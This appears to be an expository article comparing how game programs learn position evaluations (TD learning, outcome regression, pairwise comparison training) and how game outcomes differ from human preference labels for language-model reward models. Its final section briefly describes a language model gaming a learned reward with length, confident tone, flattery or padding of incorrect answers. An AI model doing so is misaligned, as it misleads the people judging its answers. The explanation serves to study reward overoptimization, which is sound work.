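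But TD corrects the estimate for a position, not the move played from it. It lowers the third position's estimate even if the position was good and the program missed a winning move. If the program stored a separate estimate for each position and used a learning rate of 0.1, one-step TD would lower that estimate from 0.7 to 0.65. The lower estimate may be correct if the program would make the same mistake again, since a position's value depends on who is playing it. It is wrong if the blunder was a random experiment, or if the program has since learned to avoid it. The drop in the fourth position's estimate, from 0.2 to 0.18, discourages the blunder itself by making the program less likely to enter that position again.

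Or perhaps nobody blundered and 0.7 was too high. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Over many games, the estimate for a good position should recover as the program finds better moves from it, while the estimate for a bad one should stay low.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the program's true chance of winning from some position is 60%. Ignoring draws, each result is a one or a zero, and the standard deviation is 0.49, so it would take about 96 games from that position to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.05. Outcome regression therefore has high variance, but it has no bias, because the expected result is the true winning chance for the way the program currently plays.

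Now suppose the next position is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.7, and the program estimates both values correctly. The one-step TD target then has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and 4 games are enough for the same accuracy. If both estimates are instead 0.2 too high, bootstrapping from them biases the target, which averages 0.8 instead of 0.6, and more games don't help until those estimates improve.

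TD can also combine evidence from different games. Suppose position A comes up once, leads to position B, and the program goes on to lose. The program reaches B in ten games altogether and wins seven of them. Outcome regression would value A at 0, the result of its only game, while one-step TD would value it at 0.7, the average result from B. The second estimate is more sensible, since the chance of winning from B doesn't depend on how the players got there.

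The disadvantage is that the result is slow to affect the estimates for early positions. If every position has a separate estimate and all of them start at 0.5, the first loss changes only the last estimate under one-step TD. In a game with forty turns for the program, it would have to play through the same positions at least forty times before the result changed the first estimate. A larger λ speeds this up. Ten turns before the last position, the result counts for about 3% of its full weight at λ = 0.7 and about 60% at λ = 0.95. Tesauro suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it during training, which makes sense because early estimates are poor targets. A neural network also spreads each correction to similar positions, so learning is faster in practice than in this example.

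TD(λ) provably comes close to the best possible parameters, but, as Baxter and colleagues explain, the proof requires a linear evaluation function and moves that don't depend on the parameters being trained. A neural network that plays against itself meets neither condition, so the evidence for using TD in games comes from experiments.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon suits a program that evaluates positions well and looks ahead very little. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the possibilities by several hundred. TD-Gammon, which Tesauro developed at IBM, used a neural network to score the position after every legal move and picked the move with the best score. The network had four outputs, one for each side's chance of an ordinary win and one for each side's chance of a gammon, a win worth double.

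Tesauro started TD-Gammon with random weights and had it play both sides. The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. The network changed its weights after every move using TD(λ), in which each new TD error also corrects earlier estimates, with smaller corrections for older ones. Within a few thousand games, it learned basic tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units, whose only input was the number of pieces at each location, played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. He had trained Neurogammon on expert games, and it had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

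Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input. The resulting program lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0, with more training and a search two plies deep (a ply is one side's move), lost 7 points over 38 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These samples are small for a game with so much luck, but expert judgment also suggests that the program played well. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move for certain opening rolls, tournament players largely abandoned the one that almost all experts had chosen for thirty years.

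TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, an error that should have been too large for master-level play. Tesauro explains that the positions after different legal moves look very similar, so the network makes about the same error on all of them and still ranks them correctly. Only the order of the candidates matters, as in best-of-N, and training on pairs of positions is based on the same idea.

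To see how much of this was due to TD, Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried to learn the game without it. They started with a similar network, the champion, whose 3,980 weights were all zero, and added random noise to make a challenger. The two networks played pairs of games, with the same dice rolls in both games of a pair. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later in training, the challenger had to win more. The method uses only the number of games won and has no training target for individual positions.

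After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD learning, "while providing some advantage, was not essential" to TD-Gammon's success. They attributed much of that success to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to backgammon itself, where a lucky roll can change who is winning even late in the game.

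Tesauro disputed this in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). He tested his 1992 TD networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games each. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won nearly 56%, and one with 40 won 60%. He estimated the gap between 56% and hill-climbing's 40–45% at roughly 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his network reached 41%. Its weights stayed so small that it behaved almost like a linear function, which may explain why it stopped improving.

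A program can learn respectable backgammon by hill-climbing on the number of games it wins, but TD learns to play much better with a similar network. Hill-climbing is a much cruder method than outcome regression, though, so the gap doesn't show that bootstrapping made TD better. Baxter and colleagues report that Tesauro and others who repeated his work found backgammon results insensitive to λ. If that holds up to λ = 1, outcome regression would have done about as well as TD.

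### KnightCap: updating the position the search saw

In chess, a position that looks good can be lost to a capture two moves later, so programs search several moves ahead. They score the current position by evaluating the leaf, which is the position the game would reach at the end of the search if both sides followed the best line found.

TDLeaf(λ) applies the TD(λ) rule to those leaves instead of to the positions on the board, because the leaf evaluations determine the program's moves. Midway through a queen exchange, for example, a player may appear to be a queen down. Training the function on that board position would fit it to a position the program never needs to evaluate statically.

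Baxter and colleagues tested the method on KnightCap, a chess program with a linear evaluation function. They set all its weights except the piece values to zero and had it play people and other programs on the Free Internet Chess Server. Without learning, its rating was 1650 after 25 games. With learning on and λ = 0.7, it reached 2110 in 308 games. By the Elo formula, a gain of 460 points means an expected score of about 93% against its former self. A variant that used search to choose moves but applied the learning updates to the positions on the board gained about 200 points in 300 games. *KnightCap*, a companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives the final rating as 2150, a difference smaller than the ratings' standard deviation of about 50 points. It also reports two repeat runs with similar results, although one took nearly twice as long to reach 2150, partly because the program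 was short of memory.

The team attributes KnightCap's fast learning mainly to its starting weights and its opponents, rather than to the update rule. KnightCap began with sensible piece values and all its other weights at zero, so small changes to those other weights could completely reorder positions with equal material. Players on the server prefer opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap met stronger ones as it improved. These opponents also led it into positions it misjudged and would rarely have found on its own.

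Two further experiments support parts of this account. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from 1260 to about 1540 in more than 1,000 games. A version that started with sensible piece values but learned from 600 games against itself lost a 100-game match to the internet-trained version by 89 points to 11. Chess has no dice to vary the games, so a deterministic program that plays itself tends to repeat similar ones.

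The 460-point gain is also measured against a weak baseline, a program with most of its knowledge removed. KnightCap was perhaps 50 to 100 points weaker with hand-coded weights than with the learned ones, so a programmer could already have written down most of what it learned in those 308 games. The learning is still impressive for three days of play, and it saved the work of tuning the weights by hand.

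KnightCap's team modified the TD(λ) rule because a rise in the program's evaluation could mean that the opponent had blundered, and they didn't want the program to learn to expect blunders. They set positive TD errors to zero unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. In the lost game above, this could remove the +0.1 at the second position, and the first two errors at λ = 0.7 would become −0.31 and −0.45. The drawback is that deleting some of the positive errors pushes the estimates down, since positive and negative TD errors would cancel on average if the estimates were perfect.

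Updating the leaves of the search tree made no significant difference in backgammon. Baxter's team started with a network that had already learned from 270,000 games of ordinary TD(λ), trained one copy with each of their two variants for another 50,000 games, and tested both against the original over 1,600 games. Neither copy was significantly better or worse. The search was only two plies deep, compared with five to ten in chess, so the leaves were probably similar to the positions on the board.

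Neither KnightCap paper compares λ = 0.7 with outcome regression. Baxter and colleagues suggest that λ = 1 might work better at first for a program with a very bad evaluation function, because such a program's later estimates are unreliable. They cite another chess experiment, by Don Beal and Martin Smith, in which a program learned sensible piece values from self-play with λ = 0.95, which is much closer to outcome regression than to one-step TD.

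### Giraffe: learning from fragments of games

KnightCap used TDLeaf to learn the weights of features its programmers had chosen. Lai wanted Giraffe to learn the features too, so he gave it a neural network with 363 fairly basic inputs, such as the location of each piece and the weakest attacker of each square. To vary the training games, he took 5 million positions from a database of computer games and made one random legal move in each. Giraffe played against itself for 12 moves from each resulting position, and Lai updated the network using TDLeaf with λ = 0.7.

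In Lai's worked example, the score rises by 10 after one move, falls by 30 after four and rises by 50 after seven. After discounting, these changes contribute 7, −7.2 and 4.1 to the error for the starting position, for a total of about 3.9 (his table gives 4.10). The largest change contributes least because it happens last. The discount reflects a guess that a sudden change in score is more likely to be due to a recent misjudgment than to an old one.

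Many of these fragments must have stopped long before checkmate, so the true result could affect training only when play or search reached the end of a game. Giraffe therefore relied heavily on its own estimates. It helped that Lai had first trained the network on a simple count of material. He expected that starting from random weights would have taken extremely long.

Lai measured progress on 1,500 test positions that require strategic judgment and were not used in training. Over 72 hours of training on a 20-core machine, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000. Leading chess engines of the time had comparable scores. With a second network guiding the search, Giraffe played at about the level of an International Master. This shows that TD can train a good evaluation function with few hand-made features. Lai did not train the same network on final results, so he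 did not test his argument about signal and noise in his own program.

TD can also credit the wrong feature. The Chessprogramming wiki reproduces a 2002 post by Bas Hamstra, who tried TD in his chess engine. When the engine lost after falling a piece behind, the winner usually also had more mobility (available moves). TD kept raising the weight on mobility until it was absurdly high, even though the engine lacked mobility because it was missing a piece. Outcome regression has the same weakness because it also learns from whatever goes along with winning.

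### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: the final result as the target

DeepMind's Go programs went back to outcome regression. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, used the final result of each game as the value target for every position in it. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess. The original AlphaGo's value network also learned from the results of self-play games, but DeepMind took only one position from each game. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network trained on many positions from each game can memorise the games instead of learning to judge positions.

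These programs became stronger than any human player, so bootstrapped targets can't be necessary for learning to evaluate positions, though they may still be useful. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, about 94,000 times as many as KnightCap needed to gain 460 rating points. With that much data, the high variance of single results matters much less.

AlphaGo Zero also learned about individual moves from its search, which evaluated 1,600 positions for each move played. Training adjusted the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, so the network could learn that a move was bad even in a game it won. The search relied on the value network's estimates, so a kind of bootstrapping influenced which moves the program played and learned, although it was absent from the value target.

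The contrast suggests that TD is most useful when games are scarce and the estimates are already reasonable, as they were for KnightCap. When games are easy to generate, the final result is an attractive target because it doesn't contain the errors in the network's own estimates. But KnightCap and AlphaGo Zero also differed in their games, networks, opponents and computing power, so comparing them can't show how much the target mattered.

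### The same program with different targets

Cohen-Solal ran a more controlled comparison on nine board games, including Othello, Hex and Amazons. He trained small neural networks by self-play for 48 hours each and varied the training target. One version used the game's final result. Another used the value that the program's search gave each position. This target is bootstrapped, but it differs from TD(λ) because it comes from a search of the current position rather than from the next position in the game. A third version used search values for every position in the search tree, including those never reached in play.

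He combined each version with two kinds of search: alpha-beta, a faster form of the ordinary look-ahead search, and Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its time on the moves that have looked best so far. He repeated the experiment 32 times and had the trained networks play each other. Averaged over the nine games, they won the following share of their matches:

| Value target | Positions used for training | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta search |
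|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | Those in the game | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Search value | Those in the game | 61.6% | 38.5% |
| Search value | All those in the search tree | 53.1% | 70.7% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same kind of positions with different targets. The search value was better with both kinds of search, and it doubled the win rate with Monte Carlo tree search. The pattern varied between games. In Othello, the final result did slightly better than either alternative with Monte Carlo tree search. With alpha-beta, it did clearly better than search values for the positions in the game.

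The experiment strongly favoured bootstrapping in at least two ways. At two seconds of search per move, 48 hours allows at most 86,400 moves, perhaps one or two thousand games, which is very little data for a method with high variance.

The programs also played many random moves to explore. The share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero during training, so about half of all training moves were random. The final result of such a game is weak evidence of how a position would turn out with good play, whereas the search value is calculated as if both sides choose their best moves from there on. The memory of past positions held up to a million entries, so the results of the earliest, almost random games stayed in the training data until the end. AlphaGo Zero used its search to choose moves throughout training, so its results were much better evidence about good play. Cohen-Solal's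 comparison therefore supports bootstrapped targets for short training runs with heavy exploration, but it doesn't show that they would have improved AlphaGo Zero.

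## Can a program learn to evaluate positions by comparing them in pairs?

Outcome regression and TD learning both train an evaluation function to predict a number. To choose a move, though, a program only has to rank the positions it could reach, so programmers have also trained evaluation functions on pairs of positions. Comparison training uses an expert's moves as preference judgments and trains the function to score the position after each of those moves higher than the positions after the other legal moves. The chess program DeepChess learned from game outcomes instead, by comparing a position from a game that White won with a position from a game that White lost.

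### Learning from the expert's move

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, by 1967 Arthur Samuel was tuning his checkers program by counting how often a feature rated another move above the one an expert had played. In the late 1980s, Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* applied the same idea to neural networks and named it comparison training. An earlier backgammon network had learned from an expert's numerical scores for individual moves, but scoring every move, including all the bad ones, takes an expert a very long time. Tesauro instead recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and treated each position he chose as better than all those he passed up.

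Tesauro's network takes two positions, a and b, and learns to output 1 if a is better and 0 if b is. An unrestricted network could rank positions inconsistently, with a above b, b above c and c above a. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number V, and the output depends only on the difference between the two numbers. With the usual logistic output, this is the Bradley–Terry model with V as the score. After training, either half can be used alone as an evaluation function.

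Tesauro trained separate networks for five types of position. In the largest and hardest category, the new network chose the same move as he did on 65% of test positions, compared with 58% for the old one, and it had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. Against Gammontool, a commercial program, the old networks won 59% of 500 games and the new ones won 64% of 2,000. Against Tesauro, the win rate rose from about 35% in 100 games to 42% in 400. The improvement against Gammontool is about two standard errors, but the one against Tesauro could easily be due to chance.

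The new networks also had simpler inputs and no hidden layer, so the gains may not all come from training on pairs. Tesauro thought the new networks might blunder less partly because their training no longer included the errors in the old expert scores. Neurogammon used comparison training, and Tesauro later designed TD-Gammon partly to compare such training on expert examples with learning from self-play.

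### From backgammon to Chinese chess

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess*, used a simpler update for a linear evaluation function, V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of position s and w their weights. Let s₁ be the position after the expert's move, and S the set of alternatives that currently score higher. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s_i\in S}\big[\varphi(s_1)-\varphi(s_i)\big]$$

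Suppose a program gives 300 points for each pawn of advantage and nothing for mobility. The expert plays a move that leaves material even and gives the player 8 safe moves. Two alternatives would have left the player a pawn ahead, but with only 4 and 2 safe moves. Both score 300 to the expert's 0, so both belong to S. On average, the expert's move leaves the player with one pawn fewer and five more safe moves than the alternatives, so the weights change from 300 and 0 to 299 and 5. If the program trained on this position alone, the expert's move would score highest after 16 updates, and the weights would then stop changing. With the Bradley–Terry loss, training would keep increasing the expert move's lead, in smaller and smaller steps.

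As KnightCap did with TD learning, Tseng's team searched a few moves ahead and compared the positions at the ends of the best lines. They trained on a million positions from expert games and tested the result in Chimo, which had come second at the 2015 Computer Olympiad. With the same features and search, the learned weights scored 86.58% against the hand-tuned ones over 2,142 games. The team then increased the number of features from 226 to 120,690, mostly by adding one for each combination of two pieces' locations. The larger version scored 81.65% against the smaller trained one, also over 2,142 games.

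The test against hand-tuned weights is good evidence that comparison training can replace manual tuning, since only the weights changed. This matters when there are too many weights to set by hand, as in the second test, which involved 120,000.

Tseng and colleagues also describe two famous programs that used the method. Tesauro used it to tune some of the weights in Deep Blue, and Kunihito Hoki used it for Bonanza, which won the 2006 World Computer Shogi Championship. Most leading shogi programs then adopted it. Deep Blue is weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests, because Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the evaluation function as only one of several reasons it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, along with special chips and massively parallel search.

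All these programs treat the expert's move as the best one. If another move was equally good, it is still labeled as worse.

### DeepChess: positions from won and lost games

David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016), in *DeepChess*, avoided that assumption by using only the results of games. They took 221,695 games won by White and 164,387 won by Black from a database of computer chess, and ignored draws, which had not helped in their experiments. From each game they picked ten random positions, leaving out the first five moves and any position where the next move was a capture. Each training pair had one position from a White win and one from a Black win, in random order.

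The network first converts each position into 100 numbers, using layers that had already learned to compress and reconstruct chess positions without seeing any results. Further layers combine the two lists and produce two outputs, o₁ and o₂. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$p = \frac{e^{o_1}}{e^{o_1}+e^{o_2}}, \qquad \ell = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the first position is from the White win}\\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if the second one is}\end{cases}$$

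This looks like the Bradley–Terry loss, but o₁ isn't the score of the first position, because the later layers combine information from both positions. Neither position has a score of its own, so the network's comparisons can form cycles, which Tesauro's design prevented. David's team had to rewrite the search to store the best position found so far instead of the best score. If the comparisons formed a cycle, the chosen move could depend on the order in which the search examined the positions.

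To test playing strength, the team put a compressed version of the network into Falcon, an existing chess program, in place of its hand-tuned evaluation function of more than 100 parameters. Each match lasted 100 games, with 30 minutes per game for the opponent:

| Opponent | DeepChess's time per game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 30 minutes | 59–41 |
| Falcon | 30 minutes | 51.5–48.5 |
| Falcon | 2 hours | 63.5–36.5 |

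The even match with Falcon is impressive because DeepChess evaluated positions four times more slowly. The two-hour match compensated for this difference in speed, and its result suggests that DeepChess's evaluations were better than Falcon's. The standard error over 100 games can be as high as 5 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but a score of 63.5 points is unlikely to be luck.

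### Trillions of pairs from 386,082 results

David and colleagues present the huge number of possible pairs as an advantage of their method. A million positions from won games and a million from lost games give 10¹² pairs, or 2 × 10¹² counting both orders. Their training set allowed about 6.5 × 10¹². They trained the network on a billion of these, with almost no repeats, and concluded that this guaranteed the network would not overfit.

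But pairing positions from won and lost games adds no new outcomes. Three positions from won games and two from lost games make six pairs from only five results. If White was winning one of the two lost games and then blundered, that one misleading result can put the wrong label on three of the six pairs. However many pairs the DeepChess team drew, all the labels came from 386,082 results, each worth at most one bit, for a total of at most about 48 kilobytes.

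New pairs still reuse the same positions. Over a billion pairs, each position from a White win appeared about 470 times and each position from a White loss about 650 times, and the position from the win was always the correct choice. A network that memorised which positions came from White wins would get every pair right, including pairs it had never seen. This network had roughly a million weights, so some memorisation is plausible.

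Accuracy was 98.2% in training and 98.0% on held-out positions, but this may not rule out overfitting, because both sets may include positions from the same games. The team set aside 100,000 positions from each class and does not mention separating them by game. If the team chose those positions at random, nearly every one had several others from the same game in the training set, often with much the same pawns on the same squares. AlphaGo's developers avoided this problem by taking one position per game.

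Accuracy on crossed pairs also overstates how well a program evaluates positions. Imagine a judge who can tell the result from 80% of positions and guesses on the other 20%. This judge is right 90% of the time on single positions. On crossed pairs, the judge has to guess only when both positions are unclear, which happens 4% of the time, so the judge is right 98% of the time. In a real game, the program has to choose between positions that differ by a few moves, which is much harder than comparing positions from two unrelated games.

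None of this undermines the match results, since memorising old games would hardly help against Falcon. But David's team did not train the same network to predict results from single positions, so the matches don't show that pairing helped. Pairing does change the objective by giving wins and losses equal weight and training the network to separate them, without requiring an accurate winning chance for either position.

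### Othello: five methods on the same features

Runarsson and Lucas (2014) made a much better controlled comparison in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*. They trained linear evaluation functions on 1,000 games from the French Othello League and tested them on another 1,000, using five methods and two sets of features. The small set has 192 weights, three for each square (empty, black or white). The large set has 6,561 weights, each for one arrangement of pieces on a group of four to six squares (an n-tuple).

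In preference learning, the position after the expert's move should lead every alternative by at least 1. Write s⁺ for the chosen position and s⁻ for a rejected one. The software minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \max\Big(0,\; 1 - w\cdot\big[\varphi(s^+)-\varphi(s^-)\big]\Big)^2$$

where C sets how much violations matter compared with large weights. A pair stops contributing once the lead reaches 1.

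Runarsson and Lucas tried two ways of handling the players' colours. With *output negation*, one function scores every board from Black's point of view, and Black picks the highest score while White picks the lowest. With *board inversion*, the program swaps the colours whenever White moves, so it always evaluates the board as Black and picks the highest score. The choice between the two had a large effect on the results.

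The Bradley–Terry fit compares all the legal moves at once. The probability of choosing a move is e^V for the position it leads to, divided by the sum of e^V over the positions reached by all legal moves. Direct classification doesn't use pairs and aims to score every chosen position above +1 and every rejected one below −1. The last method, least-squares TD, fits the weights to game results instead of move choices. It solves the TD equations directly, without a learning rate.

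With the large set of features, the methods predicted the experts' moves in the test games as follows:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Preference learning, board inversion | 53% |
| Preference learning, output negation | Second best |
| Bradley–Terry fit | About 42.5% |
| Direct classification | Similar to Bradley–Terry |
| Least-squares TD | Lowest |

With the small set, the Bradley–Terry fit was the best by a small but statistically significant amount, so neither loss is always better. The Bradley–Terry software handles the large features poorly because it records only whether a pattern is present, and a pattern can appear up to eight times on one board, counting rotations and reflections. When Runarsson and Lucas gave preference learning the same simplified features, its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 44.5%, 2 points above Bradley–Terry. Most of the gap between the methods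 therefore came from losing the counts, which is a limitation of the software, since the formula for V works equally well with counts. Runarsson and Lucas credit the remaining 2 points partly to the margin.

They think board inversion helps because each pattern learned from Black's moves also applies to White's, which in effect doubles the training data. It may also help because, with output negation, the same weights have to score boards with either player to move, although the same arrangement of pieces can be good in one case and bad in the other.

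Direct classification performed worse than Runarsson and Lucas expected. It needs one threshold for the whole game, so the best move in a terrible position has to score above it and the worst move in a winning position below it. Paired training only compares moves from the same position, so it needs no shared threshold. Sun's team found that classifiers that ignored the pairing worked well for choosing between answers to the same prompt, but this result suggests that ignoring it can hurt performance when the function is linear and the positions are very unequal.

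### What the Othello players had to learn from

Playing strength is a fairer test than predicting expert moves, which is biased against TD because TD was never trained to do it. Runarsson and Lucas held a league of 17 players, including seven from earlier research, in which each player looked one move ahead and played 32,000 games from 1,000 opening positions. The player trained by preference learning with board inversion and the large features beat every opponent head to head. Its closest rival, trained with a mixture of TD and simulated evolution, lost to it by 1,134.5 points to 865.5. That rival did better against the weak players, perhaps because its training included more bad play.

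Preference learning got far more information than TD from the same 1,000 training games, so the result doesn't show that learning from pairs is the better method. TD got only 1,000 game results, while preference learning got about 438,000 comparisons between a chosen move and a rejected one. Unlike DeepChess's crossed pairs, these comparisons include a new expert decision at every turn. The strong rival, which used TD on games it generated itself, was not limited to 1,000 results and nearly kept up without any expert moves.

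In Othello, a piece in a corner can never be flipped, and a piece next to an empty corner often lets the opponent take that corner. With the small features, the weights TD learned from game results alone reflected the value of corners but not the danger of the squares beside them. By the end of a game, whoever holds the corner has often flipped the pieces on those squares as well, so playing there no longer looks like a mistake. The weights from preference learning reflected both rules, because experts avoid those squares while the corner is empty.

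Better features and more data later mattered more than the choice among these methods. *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (2014) reports that a player with just 288 weights, covering all straight pairs of adjacent squares, beat the best entry in an online Othello league. In *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017) trained a convolutional network to pick the expert's move from the 60 possible squares, without comparing positions in pairs. It predicted 62.7% of moves and won 93.9% of its games against Runarsson and Lucas's best player. Their data came from 119,339 games instead of 1,000, and the network was far more flexible, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the loss.

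Liskowski and colleagues also found that agreement with experts is a limited measure of strength. Among their networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy in predicting expert moves added about 1.7 percentage points to the win rate against 13 older players. But a program can play better than the experts by choosing different moves. Edax, a strong Othello program, matched the experts on only 59.7% of moves when it searched five plies deep, yet it took about 90% of the points against their network.

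### Self-play with only a ranking of outcomes

A program that can generate its own games doesn't need expert moves, but someone has to decide what each outcome is worth. AlphaZero gets the same reward for every win, so its training doesn't favor winning quickly or by a large margin. A designer who wants quick wins can add a bonus for speed, but has to choose its size. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaZero meant to avoid this choice. It needs only a ranking of outcomes, for example wins from fastest to slowest, then draws, then losses from slowest to fastest.

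The reward is 2f − 1, where f is the share of recent games that ended worse for that player. If a win in 20 moves is better than 80% of recent outcomes, its reward is 0.6. Once the program has improved and the same win is better than only 40% of them, its reward is −0.2. The network predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss and how many moves remain, and the program converts these predictions into a value using the current ranking. The network doesn't predict the rewards directly because they keep changing.

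Schmidt and colleagues show that the same reward can be computed from pairs. Each game's outcome is compared with every other recent outcome and gets a point for each one it beats. The average of these points gives the game's place in the ranking. Their program kept the last 125 games, which make 7,750 pairs. These pairs contain no more information than one sorted list of the 125 outcomes, and the same point applies to DeepChess's trillions of pairs.

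The experiments used a small game in which each player has a chess king and tries to reach the far side of a 3-by-9 board or capture the other king. After every 25 training games, the program played an 18-game match against a perfect player. With AlphaZero's ordinary reward, it never learned to win as fast and lose as slowly as possible. With a hand-tuned bonus for speed, it learned this quickly, but the matches were scored with the same bonus. With the ranking method, it started more slowly because it had no past games to rank and moved at random, but it then reached optimal play in a comparable time. These results don't show how well the method would work in chess or Go.

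Ranking outcomes also doesn't remove the need to decide how much better one is than another, because the gaps between rewards affect the program's choices. Suppose the last 100 games were 10 losses and 90 wins, all of different lengths. The slowest win earns −0.8, a typical loss −0.9 and the fastest win 0.98. An even gamble between the fastest win and a typical loss averages 0.04, so the program would prefer it to a certain but slow win. Under AlphaZero's ordinary reward, the gamble averages 0 and the certain win earns 1.

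As a partial remedy, Schmidt's team reduce the credit from 1 to α when one game beats another only on speed. The designer then has to choose a number again, and the value the team tested, α = 0.5, is too large here. By their formula, the gamble would still score higher, averaging −0.18 while the slow win would earn −0.35. The kings' game has no dice, so a perfect player never faces such a gamble, and any reward that preserves the ranking leads to the same best moves.

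## How do game outcomes differ from judgments of language-model answers?

Game outcomes and preference judgments can share a loss function, but they have quite different properties:

| | Game outcomes | Preference judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the label | The rules | A person, or a language model acting as judge |
| Source of noise | Blunders, dice and later moves | Disagreement, inconsistency and bias among judges |
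| Comparisons per item | Thousands for a rated player, often one for a position | Usually one per answer |
| Are new labels free? | Yes, apart from computing time | No, if people give them |
| Can play continue from the middle? | Yes, and the rules decide the result | A model can finish the answer, but someone has to judge it |
| How a program can game the label | By exploiting weak opponents or software bugs | With length, confident tone, flattery or formatting |
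| Does the standard change? | No, though opponents improve | Yes, with the judge, the instructions and the time |

The noise in a game outcome comes from the moves that follow a position, so playing the position out many times averages the noise away, at least for one pair of players. When annotators compare two answers, the noise is in the label itself, because a second annotator may prefer the other answer, and so may the first annotator on another day. Asking more people reveals the majority's opinion but doesn't correct an error that most of them share, such as believing a false statement made confidently.

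A chess program can evaluate a position in the middle of a game by playing 100 games from it and counting the wins. A language model can also finish a half-written answer 100 times, but then someone has to judge all 100 answers. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown out. Problems with checkable answers are an exception, because a program can finish a half-written solution to a mathematics problem many times and count the correct results.

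A game program can learn a trick that works only against a weak training partner, but it can't win by making a lost position look good. A language model can win votes with text that looks better without being better. A reward model trained on those votes then gives high scores to the same kind of text, which is one way overoptimization happens.

The rules of chess stay the same from year to year, but Lambert notes that people's preferences drift, even during labelling, and depend on how the question is framed. Reinforcement learning theory assumes a fixed reward, as in games. Lambert therefore argues that developers who optimise a learned reward are using the algorithms without their theoretical guarantees.

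### How often annotators agree

Two people who read the record of a finished game will agree on who won, but they may disagree about which of two language-model answers is better. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports that its researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs of summaries. Such disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can appear when it is tested against human judgments.

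Suppose the same share p of annotators prefers the more popular summary in every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 73% when p is about 84%. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 84% of individual labels. If instead everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest, the agreement rate is still 73%, but the same model matches only 73% of labels. The highest possible pairwise accuracy is therefore between 73% and 84%, depending on how evenly disagreement is spread across the pairs.

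The largest reward model in the later rebuild of Stiennon's system reached 69%, which is not far below this ceiling. The comparison is rough because the ceiling comes from researchers' judgments and the test labels came from hired labellers, who may have agreed with each other more or less often than the researchers did.

### Thousands of comparisons or one

Sun and colleagues contrast reward-model training with a ranking of 130 chatbots that used more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. With that many results against opponents of about equal strength, a chatbot's Elo rating would have a standard error of about 2 points. In training data for a reward model, each answer usually appears in a single comparison, so N answers have only N/2 comparisons.

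Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun et al. compare this to sorting, which needs about that many comparisons even when every one is correct. For 130 chatbots, N log N is about 630, so 1.7 million comparisons are plenty. For 100,000 answers, it is about 1.2 million, but the training data would contain only 50,000 comparisons. These figures are rough because the bound leaves out a constant factor.

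Linking N answers together takes at least N − 1 comparisons. N/2 comparisons leave them in separate pairs, so there is no way to determine one pair's scores relative to another's.

The link between answers has to come from features they share, such as whether they cite a source. Fifty thousand comparisons are more than enough to estimate the effect of one such feature, but far too few to estimate 100,000 separate scores.

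A reward model can go wrong when it relies on a feature that predicts people's choices but isn't the reason for them. Suppose every pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, annotators always choose the correct one, and the correct one is also longer in 95% of pairs. A model that scores answers only by length gets 95% of the pairs right. It does just as well on held-out pairs from the same source, so the usual test doesn't reveal the problem. If a policy then learns to pad its incorrect answers, the model will score them above shorter correct ones. A chatbot ranking avoids this error because each chatbot's rating comes from its own results. A chatbot that wins with short answers gets a high rating even if most good chatbots write long ones.

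The features can also leave out something that matters. If a language model represents a proof almost the same way after one sign is changed to make it wrong, a small network that scores those representations will give both versions almost the same score. More labels won't help much unless the representation changes too.

Game programs face the same shortage when they evaluate positions instead of players. Few chess positions recur after the opening, so KnightCap and DeepChess also had to generalise from features. But a self-play program that gives a feature too much weight will play for it and often lose, which provides new labels for the kind of position it overrates. This correction can fail, as it did when Hamstra's engine kept raising the weight on mobility. A reward model gets no such correction unless someone collects new judgments of the answers the policy has started to write, as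 Christiano's team did with clips of Pong.

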